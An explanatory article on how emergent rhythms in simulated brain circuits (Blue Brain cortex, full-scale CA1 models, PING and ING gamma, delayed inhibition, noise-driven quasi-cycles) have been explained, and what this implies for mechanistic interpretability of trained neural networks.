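# What explaining emergent oscillations in simulated brains teaches mechanistic interpretability

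## Brain rhythms, simulated circuits and the problem of explaining them

Brain rhythms, or neural oscillations, are rises and falls in the activity of large groups of neurons that repeat at roughly regular intervals. Some repeat about once a second and others nearly two hundred times a second. Neuroscientists detect them with electrodes on the scalp or inside the brain, and link particular rhythms to walking, dreaming sleep and storing memories. Rhythms also appear in computer simulations of brain circuits, including some whose builders put in neurons and connections but no component to set a rhythm.

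The computer running such a simulation stores every voltage and connection, so a researcher can look up any of them, or delete any neuron and run the simulation again. Even so, explaining why the rhythm is there has often taken years of further work. People who study artificial neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, have a similar problem. They can read every number in a trained network and still not know how it does what it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts and how they interact.

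### Excitation, inhibition and the local field potential

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a very short electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. Spikes from excitatory neurons push the receiving cell towards its threshold, while spikes from inhibitory neurons hold it back. In the cortex and the hippocampus (a structure important for memory and navigation), the main excitatory neurons are pyramidal cells, and the local inhibitory neurons are interneurons. Some interneurons, called PV+ cells, contain the protein parvalbumin. They fire fast, and many of them contact pyramidal cells at or near the cell body, where they are well placed to prevent a spike. Much of the work on simulated rhythms concerns CA1, a region of the hippocampus whose cells and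 connections researchers have measured unusually well.

When current enters a neuron at a synapse, it leaves elsewhere and returns through the fluid between cells. An electrode in that fluid registers the sum of these return currents from many cells, called the local field potential (LFP), rather than the voltage of any one neuron. Synaptic currents make up much of the LFP, although each is small. *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis*, which deals with scalp recordings, reports that a spike measures 70–110 millivolts but lasts about 0.3 milliseconds, while the response to a synaptic input measures 0.1–10 millivolts and lasts 10–20 milliseconds. The synaptic responses of neighbouring cells therefore last long enough to overlap and add up, while spikes are mostly too brief to do so.

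The LFP is a sum, so very different patterns of current can produce the same trace. According to *Oscillations and Spike Entrainment*, an oscillation in the field potential "does not imply any particular circuit or cellular mechanism".

### How a power spectrum shows a rhythm

Any recording can be written as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and a power spectrum plots the strength of each. In brain recordings, power falls as frequency rises, roughly in proportion to 1/f^β, where f is the frequency and β sets the steepness. This background contains no rhythm. *Separating Neural Oscillations from Aperiodic 1/f Activity* (Gerster, Waterstraat and colleagues, 2022) explains that a rhythm appears as a distinct peak above the background. The position of the peak gives the rhythm's frequency.

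A common shortcut is to filter the recording so that only one frequency band remains, say 5–10 Hz. The result nearly always looks wavy. Gerster's group object that the band contains background as well as rhythm, so a change in the background can be mistaken for a change in the rhythm. Liu, Henin and colleagues (2022) warn in *A consensus statement on detection of hippocampal sharp wave ripples* that filtering can also make a single sharp blip look like a fast oscillation. *Aperiodic 1/f noise drives ripple activity in humans* (2026) reports events that look like real ripples even in simulated data. One stricter rule, from *Novel cyclic homogeneous oscillation detection method for high accuracy and specific characterization*, requires a peak above the background in both time and frequency, and at least two full cycles. Anyone trying to explain a rhythm in a simulation first needs to establish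 that the rhythm exists.

Three bands matter most in the hippocampus. Theta runs at roughly 4–12 Hz and accompanies locomotion and REM sleep, as Romani, Antonietti and colleagues (2024) note in *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus*. Gamma runs at roughly 30–80 Hz, and in CA1 its strength often rises and falls with each theta cycle. Ripples come in short bursts at roughly 140–220 Hz, and so many cells fire together in a ripple that their spikes show up in the field potential. The limits of these bands are conventions. Liu and colleagues put rodent ripples at 110–180 Hz but found laboratories using limits anywhere from 100 to 250 Hz, so two papers on ripples may not cover exactly the same events.

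### Building a circuit out of equations

A simulation is a sequence of states that stands for another sequence of states, in the definition that Irvine, in *Simulation in computational neuroscience*, takes from the philosopher Wendy Parker. The program starts from the state at one moment, calculates the state a fraction of a millisecond later, and repeats. For a single neuron the state can be as little as one number, its voltage V, which changes according to an equation such as

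C · dV/dt = g_L(E_L − V) + I_syn + I_in

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The term with g_L is a leak that draws the voltage back to its resting value E_L, I_syn is the current arriving through synapses, and I_in is the current the experimenter injects. In the simplest models, the program records a spike when V reaches a threshold, then resets V. More detailed models add terms for ion channels, pores that open and close with the voltage, so the equations themselves produce the spike. The most detailed models also divide each neuron into many compartments, each with its own voltage, to capture the cell's shape.

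When a neuron fires, the conductance g(t) of its synapse onto the receiving cell rises after a short delay and then fades over some milliseconds. The resulting current is g(t)(E_syn − V), where E_syn is the synapse's reversal potential and V is the receiving cell's voltage. The current pushes the cell towards firing if E_syn is well above the firing threshold, and holds it back if E_syn is near or below the resting voltage. How long these currents last matters a great deal for rhythms.

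Modellers choose how much biological detail to keep. A minimal model may consist of a few equations for the average activity of whole populations of neurons. More detailed models simulate networks of "point" neurons, which have no shape. *Large-Scale Mechanistic Models of Brain Circuits with Biophysically and Morphologically Detailed Neurons* (Dura-Bernal, Herrera and colleagues, 2024) describes such models of the whole of CA1, with 288,000 cells for a mouse and 5.28 million for a human. Networks of neurons with realistic shapes need far more computation, up to thousands of processor-core hours for one second of simulated time.

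A full-scale model has as many neurons as the real region. Bezaire, Raikov and colleagues (2016), in *Interneuronal mechanisms of hippocampal theta oscillations in a full-scale model*, point out one practical reason to build one. Each cell in a scaled-down network of realistic neurons receives too few inputs, so the network stays silent unless the modeller strengthens the synapses beyond their measured values. Nobody has measured everything a full-scale model needs, however, and Dura-Bernal and colleagues describe filling the gaps with educated guesses, such as values from similar brain regions or other species, as a normal part of modelling.

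### The Blue Brain reconstruction

A well-known early example came from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated piece of cortex from a two-week-old rat, with a volume of about 0.29 cubic millimetres, some 31,000 neurons of 55 anatomical types and some 37 million synapses. The team worked from sparse measurements and used general rules to predict unrecorded connections.

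They then held the neurons close to threshold with a steady current, to imitate earlier experiments on slices of living tissue. The network began to burst about once a second. Each burst started in layer 5 of the cortex's six layers, spread down to layer 6 and then up towards the surface. The bursts resembled those experimenters had seen in real slices.

Experimenters usually keep slices in fluid with about twice the calcium of the living brain, and calcium affects how readily synapses release their transmitter. When Markram's group lowered the simulated calcium to the living level, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. The group then recorded from real slices at both levels and found the same change, which is good evidence that the simulation had got something right about the tissue.

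Why it happened is less clear. Lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 millimolar weakened excitation more than inhibition, shifting the balance towards inhibition by a factor of about 3.5. The team also silenced groups of cells one at a time. Blocking the interneurons that contact cell bodies pushed the network towards synchronous bursting more than blocking other interneurons did, while blocking pyramidal cells pushed it away from bursting. Markram and colleagues concluded only that the mechanism "is likely to involve" the different calcium sensitivities of the synapses. This might explain why inhibition becomes too weak to contain a burst, but not why the next burst comes after a second rather than a fifth of a second.

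### When a rhythm counts as emergent

Irvine observes that the Blue Brain team programmed in only low-level features of neurons and their connections, so anything else the simulation does emerges from their combined activity. This is a fair starting point but too broad, because it would include a rhythm that the modellers had deliberately tuned the model to produce. Under a stricter, operational definition, a rhythm is emergent if the modellers supplied no rhythmic input and did not adjust the model until the rhythm appeared, since the interaction of the parts must then have produced it.

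The Blue Brain bursts do fairly well by this standard. The drive was steady, and the change from bursting to irregular firing appeared in all 42 statistical variants of the circuit that the team built. Their phrase "without parameter tuning" needs qualifying, because they raised published estimates of synaptic strength, about threefold for excitatory connections, until simulated pairs of cells responded like recorded pairs. Fitting synapses to recordings of cell pairs is less of a problem, though, than raising their strength until the network burst would have been.

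Harder cases arise because modellers usually know which rhythm they hope to see. Bezaire and colleagues expected theta from their model of CA1 because isolated CA1 tissue had already produced it. They fed the model random input, varied its average rate, and identified the levels at which a stable theta rhythm appeared. They report no "deliberate tuning of intrinsic parameters", which is accurate, since the input level is not intrinsic to the circuit. The search still weakens the claim, because trying many levels gives theta many chances to appear. The result supports the claim that a circuit built this way can produce theta at some level of input and activity, but leaves open whether it would do so at the level a living CA1 receives. The search hardly matters if theta holds over a wide range of inputs, but if the range is narrow, choosing the input has partly the same effect as tuning the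 circuit.

### Mechanistic interpretability

An artificial neural network passes numbers that stand for text or an image through layers of simple units. Each unit typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the procedure that the network ends up following. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

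By their definition, a person understands how a network makes decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets that person predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve a practical goal such as controlling it better. They propose to reach this understanding by splitting the network into parts, hypothesising what each part does, and testing those hypotheses.

*Reading activations* means recording what the units do while the network processes an input. This shows which activations accompany which inputs, but not whether they have any effect. *Ablation* means removing a part, or fixing its output at zero or at its average, and seeing what changes. The Blue Brain team did this when it silenced cell types. *Patching* means replacing an internal activation with one from another run. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome.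 A researcher saves an activation from the Colosseum run and inserts it at the same place in the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Rome, that activation carried information that decides between the two cities. Because the inserted value comes from a normal run, patching is less likely than ablation to give the rest of the network an input it never receives in ordinary use.

### Simulated brains and trained networks

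Interpretability researchers have borrowed from neuroscience for some time, and Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, would like neuroscientists to borrow methods from interpretability too. Artificial networks are usually compared with living brains, but researchers have much less access to living brains. An electrode samples a tiny share of the cells, a lesion is hard to undo, and no one can run the same animal twice from an identical state. Sharkey and colleagues emphasize that artificial networks allow a degree of access and control that is "simply not possible in biological systems".

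Full access to simulated circuits has not been enough to explain their rhythms. This suggests that poor access is not all that has held neuroscience back, and that interpretability may not go faster just because it has better access. Simulations keep much of what makes real circuits hard to explain, but a modeller can store every voltage, delete any cell type, and rerun the simulation with the same random numbers so that any difference comes from the deletion. Irvine still judges a general-purpose near replica of a complex system to be "almost as epistemically opaque as the original system". In 2024, eight years after the first full-scale CA1 model to produce theta, Romani and colleagues wrote that what triggers theta in CA1 was still unclear after more than eighty years of research.

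The modellers even had an advantage that interpretability researchers lack. Anatomists had sorted neurons into types long before anyone simulated them, so removing the PV+ cells was an obvious experiment. Sharkey and colleagues consider how to divide a trained network an open problem, because its units and layers may not be the parts that matter.

The main difference between the two cases is that a brain simulation represents something else, a brain, while a trained network is itself the thing to be explained. An explanation of a simulated rhythm can therefore be entirely correct about the simulation and wrong about the animal, because the modeller guessed a connection badly or left out a cell type. A correct account of a trained network doesn't have to hold for another system as well. But the interpretability researcher also loses an outside check. The Blue Brain team could test whether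 their result about calcium was more than a quirk of their model by recording from a slice of rat cortex. For a trained network, the evidence has to come from further experiments on that network or others like it.

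## Mathematical theory of how coupled neurons come to oscillate

The Blue Brain team could identify which cells made bursts more or less likely when silenced, but could not explain why the bursts occurred about a second apart. Mathematical theory is better suited to that kind of question. A theorist can write one or two equations for a whole population of neurons and work out whether it will oscillate, how fast, and what would change the speed, without simulating individual cells. Some of this theory dates from the 1970s, decades before the first full-scale models.

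### Negative feedback that arrives late

In a population of interneurons that inhibit one another while a steady outside input keeps them active, a small rise in firing rate produces more inhibition. The inhibition takes a few milliseconds to build up in the receiving cells, and the rate stays high until it does. The inhibition then pushes the rate down, and if it is strong enough, the rate falls below its steady value. At this lower rate the neurons inhibit one another too little, and after another delay of a few milliseconds the rate climbs again.

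Let r be the deviation of the firing rate from its steady value. The simplest equation for this loop is

τ dr/dt = −r − K r(t−Δ)

The time constant τ measures how slowly the population responds to a change in its input. The term r(t−Δ) is the deviation a time Δ ago, and the gain K is the strength of the inhibition it causes. If Δ is zero, any deviation dies away however large K is, so this loop cannot oscillate without a delay.

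To find out when it can, try the solution r = e^(iωt), which is mathematical shorthand for a wave of constant size. Here ω is the angular frequency, 2π times the number of cycles per unit of time. Substituting it gives

1 + iωτ = −K e^(−iωΔ)

Both sides are complex numbers, so they are equal only if their lengths and angles match. The lengths match when K = √(1 + ω²τ²), and the angles match when ωΔ = π − arctan(ωτ).

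The two conditions describe a wave that sustains itself by returning round the loop one full cycle late and at its original size. Inhibition inverts the wave, which is equivalent to shifting it by half a cycle. The delay and the population's slow response must supply the other half, and the angle condition gives the frequency at which they do. The slow response also shrinks the wave by a factor of √(1 + ω²τ²), which K must offset.

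With τ = 5 ms and Δ = 2 ms, trial and error gives ω ≈ 0.895 radians per millisecond. (Check: ωΔ is 1.79, arctan(ωτ) is 1.35, and the two add up to π.) That is about 142 Hz, and the critical gain is about 4.6. Keeping τ at 5 ms and changing the delay moves both numbers:

| Delay Δ | Frequency at onset | Critical gain K | Period divided by delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 269 Hz | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| 2 ms | 142 Hz | 4.6 | 3.5 |
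| 4 ms | 78 Hz | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 8 ms | 44 Hz | 1.7 | 2.9 |

A longer delay makes the rhythm slower and easier to start. If the delay stays at 2 ms and τ rises from 5 to 20 ms, the frequency drops only to about 130 Hz, but the critical gain rises to about 16. So the frequency depends mainly on the delay, while the ratio of τ to Δ determines how strong the inhibition must be to start the rhythm.

The period at onset is between two and four times the delay, whatever the values, so we can quickly check whether such a loop could produce a given rhythm. Theta at 8 Hz would need a delay of roughly 30–60 ms, and a burst every second would need 250–500 ms. Fast synapses act within a few milliseconds, so something slower must set those rhythms. For theta, the candidates include adaptation and rebound in single cells, which a later section covers.

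Part of the delay is the time a spike takes to travel, and part arises at the synapse and in the receiving cell. Travel time matters little between neighbouring cells, where Roxin and Montbrió (2009), in *How effective delays shape oscillatory dynamics in neuronal networks*, attribute the lag mainly to the time a synaptic current takes to rise and decay and to change the receiving cell's voltage. Between cells a millimetre apart, travel adds another 0.1–10 ms, so neither part is negligible even within a small patch of cortex. The synaptic delay alone can be enough to produce oscillations. Roxin and Montbrió simulated 2,000 inhibitory neurons with no transmission delay and with synapses that rose in about 1 ms and decayed in about 3 ms. The network still oscillated, and the average input current lagged the average firing rate by 2–3 ms. In recordings from pairs of real neurons, the lag is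 also rarely below a millisecond, even when the cells are neighbours.

### From a growing disturbance to a limit cycle

A disturbance to the loop dies out below the critical gain and grows above it. In the equation it would grow forever, but real firing rates cannot fall below zero or rise without limit, so the growth stops and the network settles into a repeating cycle of states. If it is pushed slightly off this cycle, it returns. Mathematicians call this a limit cycle, and they call the point where the steady state gives way to it a Hopf bifurcation.

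The rhythm can start smoothly or abruptly. In a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, its amplitude grows from zero in proportion to the square root of the distance past the threshold. In a subcritical one, it appears at full size, and over some range of parameters the steady state and the rhythm are both stable. Roxin and Montbrió concluded that fast rhythms from delayed inhibition start smoothly for any realistic relation between a neuron's input and its firing rate. *Coherent dynamics in soft-threshold integrate-and-fire networks* (2025) reports an abrupt start in equations for a different type of model neuron, with a narrow range in which both states are stable. Within such a range, whether the network oscillates can depend on its initial state, so a modeller who starts every run from the same state could miss the rhythm.

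### One cycle of PING and one of ING

Real circuits contain pyramidal cells as well as interneurons, so the loop can take two forms. Most theory of gamma rhythms concerns one or the other.

A PING cycle starts when an outside input drives many pyramidal cells to fire at nearly the same moment. Their spikes excite the interneurons, which fire within a few milliseconds and inhibit the pyramidal cells, and the circuit goes quiet. The inhibition then wears off at about the same rate in all the pyramidal cells, which brings their firing times closer together. Once the inhibition is weak enough for the outside input to overcome, the pyramidal cells fire again as a group.

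For this to work, the pyramidal cells need enough drive to fire. Their spikes must be strong enough to make the interneurons fire, and the interneurons' inhibition must be strong enough to silence the pyramidal cells. The interneurons must also stay quiet until the pyramidal cells excite them. *The PING model of gamma rhythms*, a textbook chapter, describes a network of 200 pyramidal cells and 50 interneurons that settles into a rhythm of about 45 Hz within 50 ms. The interneurons do not need to inhibit one another, since removing the synapses between them hardly changes the rhythm except to raise its frequency slightly.

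In the chapter's network of one pyramidal cell and one interneuron, the period depends more on the drive to the pyramidal cell than on the duration or strength of inhibition, at least at the settings tested. Reducing the drive by 1 per cent lengthened the period by 0.66 per cent. Making the inhibition last 1 per cent longer lengthened it by 0.14 per cent, and making it 1 per cent stronger lengthened it by 0.10 per cent. For most of the cycle, the inhibition is fading but still too strong for the drive to overcome. A gamma cycle lasts a small multiple of the roughly 10 ms over which inhibitory currents decay, but this does not mean that the duration of inhibition alone sets the frequency. *Mechanisms of Gamma Oscillations* (Buzsáki and Wang, 2012) describes models in which conduction and synaptic delays set the frequency, as they do in the delay equation. The term "PING" covers both kinds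 of model, so a researcher cannot tell from the name alone which parameter to change.

In ING, the interneurons alone generate the rhythm. An outside input drives them, and by chance some of them fire together. These spikes inhibit the rest of the population at the same moment. As the inhibition fades, the silenced cells recover at about the same time and are likely to fire together, which inhibits the population again. Buzsáki and Wang list three requirements: interneurons that inhibit one another, inhibitory currents with a suitable time course, and enough drive to make the cells fire. The time course and the drive also set the frequency. Any pyramidal cells in the circuit can follow the rhythm without helping to cause it.

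ING's weakness is its sensitivity to differences between cells. If some interneurons get more drive than others, they recover sooner and the group loses synchrony. PING has similar limits. *Macroscopic phase resetting-curves determine oscillatory coherence and signal transfer in inter-coupled neural circuits* describes a PING rhythm that starts through a Hopf bifurcation as the drive to the pyramidal cells rises, and disappears when the cells become too different.

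### How one mechanism replaces the other

PING requires interneurons that fire only in response to input from the pyramidal cells, while ING requires interneurons that fire without it. Raising the drive to the interneurons might therefore turn PING into ING. In *Toggling between gamma-frequency activity and suppression of cell assemblies*, Börgers and Walker (2013) examined what happens at intermediate levels of drive, using a model network of 160 pyramidal cells and 40 interneurons.

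In an earlier version of the model, too much drive destroyed the rhythm. The interneurons began to fire on their own at slightly different rates, and their scattered spikes kept the pyramidal cells silent. Börgers and Walker made the interneurons more realistic in two ways. They added gap junctions, direct electrical connections that keep the interneurons in step, and they gave the interneurons a "type 2" response, in which a small excitatory input just after a spike delays the next spike. In the earlier "type 1" cells, the same input would have made that spike come sooner. With only one of these changes, the network shifted gradually from PING to ING as drive increased, and the pyramidal cells skipped cycles over a fairly wide range of drives. With both changes, the shift was nearly abrupt.

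A network of two cells shows why. When the drive to the interneuron was 7.27 in the model's units, the pyramidal cell fired on every cycle and the period was about 26 ms. At 7.28, the pyramidal cell stopped firing, and the interneuron kept firing alone with a period of about 23 ms. Each pattern sustains itself. When the pyramidal cell fires, some of the excitation it causes outlasts the interneuron's spike and delays its next spike, which gives the pyramidal cell time to fire again. When the pyramidal cell does not fire, nothing delays the interneuron, and the next inhibition comes early enough to keep the pyramidal cell silent. With a type 1 interneuron, the leftover excitation instead makes the next inhibition come earlier, so the pyramidal cell tends to fire on one cycle and miss the next.

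The switch raises the rhythm's frequency from about 38 Hz to about 43 Hz. Both are ordinary gamma frequencies, so someone looking only at power spectra could mistake the switch for a slight speeding up of the same rhythm. Deleting the pyramidal cell at a drive of 7.27 should leave a gamma rhythm with a period of about 23 ms, because a silent pyramidal cell has the same effect on the interneuron as an absent one. A researcher who did this might conclude that the pyramidal cell had played no part, although it had fired on every cycle and slowed the rhythm.

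Viriyopase, Memmesheimer and Gielen (2016), in *Cooperation and competition of gamma oscillation mechanisms*, propose a general rule that when both mechanisms are possible, the one with the higher frequency suppresses the other. The two-cell example fits this rule, since the faster ING rhythm takes over as soon as it can keep the pyramidal cell silent. *Distance-dependent inhibition facilitates focality of gamma oscillations in the dentate gyrus* describes a less clean change in a model of the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. As the synapses from excitatory cells to interneurons were gradually strengthened, the model moved from ING above 50 Hz to PING near 40 Hz, with a stretch of weaker synchrony between them. Determining which mechanism produces gamma in a real circuit requires experiments on tissue, which a later section covers.

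### Populations that oscillate faster than their cells fire

In the simplest versions of PING and ING, every cell fires on nearly every cycle. In recordings, however, the field potential often shows a fast rhythm while individual cells fire rarely and irregularly. For a while it was unclear how such cells could produce a fast rhythm.

Brunel and Hakim (1999), in *Fast global oscillations in networks of integrate-and-fire neurons with low firing rates*, answered this with a simple network of 5,000 identical inhibitory neurons. Each neuron received input from 1,000 others and its own random excitation from outside the network. Each inhibitory spike took effect after 2 ms. When the outside noise was weak, total activity rose and fell about every 7 ms (roughly 140 times a second), yet the average neuron fired only about 5 times a second. On average, each neuron therefore fired in about one cycle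 in 28, and fewer than 200 of the 5,000 fired in any one cycle.

In sparse synchrony, the shared inhibition raises and lowers each neuron's chance of spiking, and random input determines which few neurons fire when that chance is high. Their spikes, summed over the population, still produce enough inhibition to bring on the next lull.

Brunel and Hakim also worked out when the rhythm should appear. During one delay Δ, the feedback must move a neuron's voltage by more than random input does. This gives the approximate condition

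C J ν₀ τ / σ ≳ √(τ/Δ)

where C is the number of inhibitory inputs per neuron, J the size of the voltage change each spike causes, ν₀ the average firing rate, τ the membrane's time constant and σ the strength of the noise. The left side compares inhibition with noise, much as K measured the strength of feedback in the simpler equation. With their values of τ = 20 ms and Δ = 2 ms, the ratio has to exceed about 3. A fuller calculation puts the period at onset between 8Δ/3 and 4Δ, which is 5.3–8 ms here and includes the 7 ms they observed.

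The delay only partly determines the frequency. Brunel and Hakim varied the same network's frequency between 70 and 180 Hz by changing only the external noise. The slowest of these rhythms fall well outside the predicted range because the formula holds only near the onset of oscillation. A network with fixed wiring can therefore produce rhythms that an experimenter would give different names.

The number of cells that fire in each cycle depends on the operating point. In *Intra-ripple frequency accommodation in an inhibitory network model for hippocampal ripple oscillations* (2024), Schieferstein, Schwalger and colleagues increased the drive to a similar network. It went from irregular firing with no rhythm to sparse synchrony, and then to a state in which every cell fired once per cycle. One family of ripple models relies on the same delayed inhibition. In the sparse form of PING, which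 Börgers and Walker call "weak PING", each pyramidal cell fires on only a small, random share of the cycles.

Sparse synchrony is hard to detect in single neurons. The neurons in Brunel and Hakim's network fired almost at random, and the 140 Hz rhythm was barely detectable in the intervals between each neuron's spikes. A researcher with full access to the simulation could easily miss the rhythm by studying the neurons one at a time. It is visible in their summed activity, or in the timing of one neuron's spikes relative to another's.

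### Rhythms kept going by noise

A network can also show a rhythm below the threshold. In the delay equation with τ = 5 ms and Δ = 2 ms, K = 4 is somewhat below the critical value of 4.6. A single disturbance then causes an oscillation at about 139 Hz that shrinks to roughly a third of its size every 20 ms, or about every three cycles. The oscillation would soon die out on its own, but real and simulated neurons constantly receive random input, which keeps restarting it. The continuing, irregular oscillation that results is called a noise-driven resonance, or quasi-cycle.

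The difference matters for an explanation because the circuit's own interactions sustain a limit cycle, whereas in a resonance the circuit selects the frequency but the rhythm stops without noise. The two are hard to tell apart by frequency, which in this example is 139 Hz below the threshold and 142 Hz at it.

The rest of the spectrum may not separate a limit cycle from a resonance either. A perfect limit cycle would give an infinitely sharp peak, but noise broadens it. Boland, Galla and McKane (2008) explain why in *How limit cycles and quasi-cycles are related in systems with intrinsic noise*. The system returns to its loop after noise pushes it off, but nothing corrects a push forwards or backwards along the loop, so timing errors build up and the rhythm gradually loses step with its own past. A resonance also loses step with its past, because each stretch of ringing dies away and random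 kicks start new ones. The power spectrum depends only on the autocorrelation, which measures how closely the signal matches its own past at each delay. Brunel and Hakim found an autocorrelation shaped like a fading wave, and therefore a broadened spectral peak, on both sides of the threshold.

The distribution of a signal's values, for example, distinguishes a limit cycle from a resonance better than the spectrum does. A limit cycle is roughly a sine wave, so its values are often near its highest and lowest points and never go far beyond them. A resonance adds up many small random kicks, so its values follow a bell curve, mostly near the middle with occasional large swings. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, is zero for a bell curve and −1.5 for a pure sine wave. *Data-Driven Diagnostics of Mechanism and Source of Sustained Oscillations* (2015) reports a value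 of −1.05 for a noisy limit cycle, which is easy to tell from zero even though the two kinds of rhythm had similar spectra.

*Emergent Oscillations in Networks of Stochastic Spiking Neurons* examines harmonics, the extra peaks at multiples of the main frequency. A small harmonic was visible at twice the main frequency in the fully developed limit cycle but not in the quasi-cycle. However, the harmonic also vanished for limit cycles in sparsely connected networks, so its absence is only weak evidence of a quasi-cycle. The amplitude of the waves in the normalised autocorrelation distinguished the two better, because it was much lower for quasi-cycles.

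In a simulation, unlike in an animal, researchers can also test a rhythm by changing the number of neurons. According to Brunel and Hakim's analysis, making the network four times larger, with the same number of inputs per neuron, should cut the variance of a noise-driven rhythm to a quarter, because random fluctuations average out. Well above the threshold, the rhythm should keep its amplitude and stay coherent for about four times as long. Near the threshold, there is no sharp boundary between the two cases, and no statistic will separate them cleanly.

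There is good evidence that some real gamma is noise-driven. *Spontaneous variability in gamma dynamics described by a damped harmonic oscillator driven by noise* (Spyropoulos, Saponati and colleagues, 2022) examines whether larger gamma cycles also last longer, using recordings from the primary visual cortex of awake macaques. An established method gave a correlation of 0.36 while the animals watched a stimulus, but 0.61 before the stimulus appeared, when the spectrum had no gamma peak. It also gave a positive correlation in artificial noise. A stricter method that kept only clearly rhythmic stretches still gave a weak positive correlation. A damped oscillator driven by noise reproduced this correlation, the spectrum, and the way the size of one cycle predicts the size of the next.

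The group points out that this oscillator is mathematically equivalent to a simple excitatory–inhibitory circuit driven by noise. This shows that such a circuit would be enough to produce the signal, but it is weaker evidence that the cortex contains one, because any linear loop with the same frequency and damping would produce much the same signal.

### When a real circuit departs from the equations

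Each of these results shows that a circuit with certain properties will oscillate at about a certain frequency. The mathematics can be correct but not apply to a particular circuit because the circuit lacks one of those properties, and some assumptions that look harmless matter a great deal.

The delay is one of them. The simple equation gives every connection the same Δ, and so did Brunel and Hakim at first. When they spread the delays evenly between zero and twice the original value, the network oscillated over a smaller range of inputs. With an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones increasingly rare, the network never oscillated. Knowing the average delay in a piece of tissue is therefore not enough to predict whether it will oscillate.

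Random variation in the number of connections did almost no harm in the same network, but it can ruin a PING rhythm. In the textbook chapter's PING network, lowering the chance of a connection between any two cells from 50 to 5 per cent nearly eliminates the rhythm. The two findings are compatible because the number of inputs varies much more, relative to its average, in the thinned-out PING network. If each cell gets n inputs on average and any two cells connect with probability p, the number varies from cell to cell by a fraction of about √((1−p)/n). This is 3 per cent for Brunel and Hakim's 1,000 inputs, but about 60 per cent for the thinned-out PING network's average of 2.5 inhibitory inputs per cell. Making that network four times larger, at the same 5 per cent, brought the rhythm back, so a scaled-down model can fail to oscillate just because it is small.

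Differences in drive between cells can also prevent an ING rhythm. Devalle, Roxin and Montbrió (2017), in *Firing rate equations require a spike synchrony mechanism*, calculated that the rhythm becomes impossible once the spread of input currents exceeds about 14.5 per cent of their central value. In simulations with a more realistic model neuron, the limit was about 6 per cent.

The same study shows how an equation can wrongly rule out a rhythm. A standard equation for the firing rate of an inhibitory population, with gradual synapses but no explicit delay, can never sustain an oscillation because it cannot meet the angle condition. The population and its synapses each respond gradually, delaying a wave by less than a quarter of a cycle, so together they fall short of the required half cycle. Yet simulated networks of spiking neurons with the same ingredients do oscillate. Devalle and colleagues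 traced the discrepancy to a variable missing from the equation, the average voltage of the neurons. When that voltage rises, many neurons fire close together. Firing resets them, which lowers both the average voltage and the firing rate. This interaction between voltage and rate adds the missing lag. Theorists had often inserted a delay by hand, which gives the right answer but obscures where the delay comes from.

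Predictions also get worse further from the threshold. For Schieferstein's network, theory predicted the drive at which the rhythm began and its frequency there, 305 Hz, and large simulations agreed well. The formula for the frequency soon failed as the drive rose further. *Coherent dynamics in soft-threshold integrate-and-fire networks* reports an error at the threshold itself, because its spiking network oscillated over a narrower range than the averaged equations predicted.

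Even when a circuit meets every condition for PING or ING, its rhythm may come from another mechanism. *Integration, coincidence detection and resonance in networks of spiking neurons expressing Gamma oscillations and asynchronous states* notes another candidate for gamma, in which excitatory "chattering" neurons act as pacemakers. Theory can establish that each of these mechanisms is sufficient, but several may be present in the same tissue. Finding out which of them a particular circuit depends on requires intervening in that circuit. In a simulation, the obvious intervention is to remove the cells or connections that only one of the mechanisms requires.

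## Removing cell types from a full-scale simulated hippocampus

Bezaire and colleagues silenced each cell type in turn in the full-scale model of CA1, which has nine. They also changed the number of connections between pyramidal cells and made all the interneurons alike. Silencing some cell types left theta unchanged, while silencing others cut its power to about a hundredth. But in several of the networks that "lost" theta, the pyramidal cells were still oscillating, at a higher frequency and more strongly than before.

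### The model and its random input

The model has 338,740 cells, about as many as the CA1 of a rat. It has 311,500 pyramidal cells, each divided into 200 compartments, and 27,240 interneurons of eight types. The network has 5.19 billion synapses. By the team's counts for each pair of cell types, about nine in ten of these synapses carry input from outside CA1. Simulating four seconds of activity took about four hours on some 3,000 processors.

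The interneuron types differ in how they fire and in where they contact pyramidal cells. PV+ and CCK+ basket cells both contact the cell body and the nearby dendrites (the branches that receive input), but CCK+ basket cells contain the molecule cholecystokinin instead of parvalbumin. Axo-axonic cells contact the start of the output fibre. O-LM and neurogliaform cells contact the far ends of the dendrites, and bistratified, ivy and Schaffer collateral-associated cells contact other parts of the dendrites. Bistratified and axo-axonic cells also contain parvalbumin, so the model has three PV+ types.

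These eight types make up about 70 per cent of known CA1 interneurons. The team left out the rest for lack of measurements, so the model's pyramidal cells probably receive too little inhibition. When the team increased inhibition to match synapse counts from electron microscopy, only 1 per cent of pyramidal cells fired, at 1.8 spikes per second, which is closer to the firing seen in living animals. They ran the silencing experiments without this correction because nobody had identified where the extra inhibition comes from.

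The model's cells fire only when they receive outside excitation. This came from 454,700 artificial cells, which represent the fibres that reach CA1 from the neighbouring region CA3 and from the entorhinal cortex. Each artificial cell fired at random times, independently of the others, so the input had no rhythm. When these cells averaged 0.65 spikes per second each, a 7.8 Hz theta rhythm appeared within one cycle of the start and kept a steady strength.

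To check whether this input was realistic, the team calculated that it amounts to about 37,900 spikes per theta cycle, close to their estimate of about 37,750 for a living CA1. The match depends on the estimate's assumption that 4 per cent of the cells in CA3 fire four spikes per cycle, the top of the reported range. If those cells fired two spikes each, the total would be about 21,400, which corresponds to an input rate of about 0.37 in the model. Theta power had already fallen to about a tenth at a rate of 0.40.

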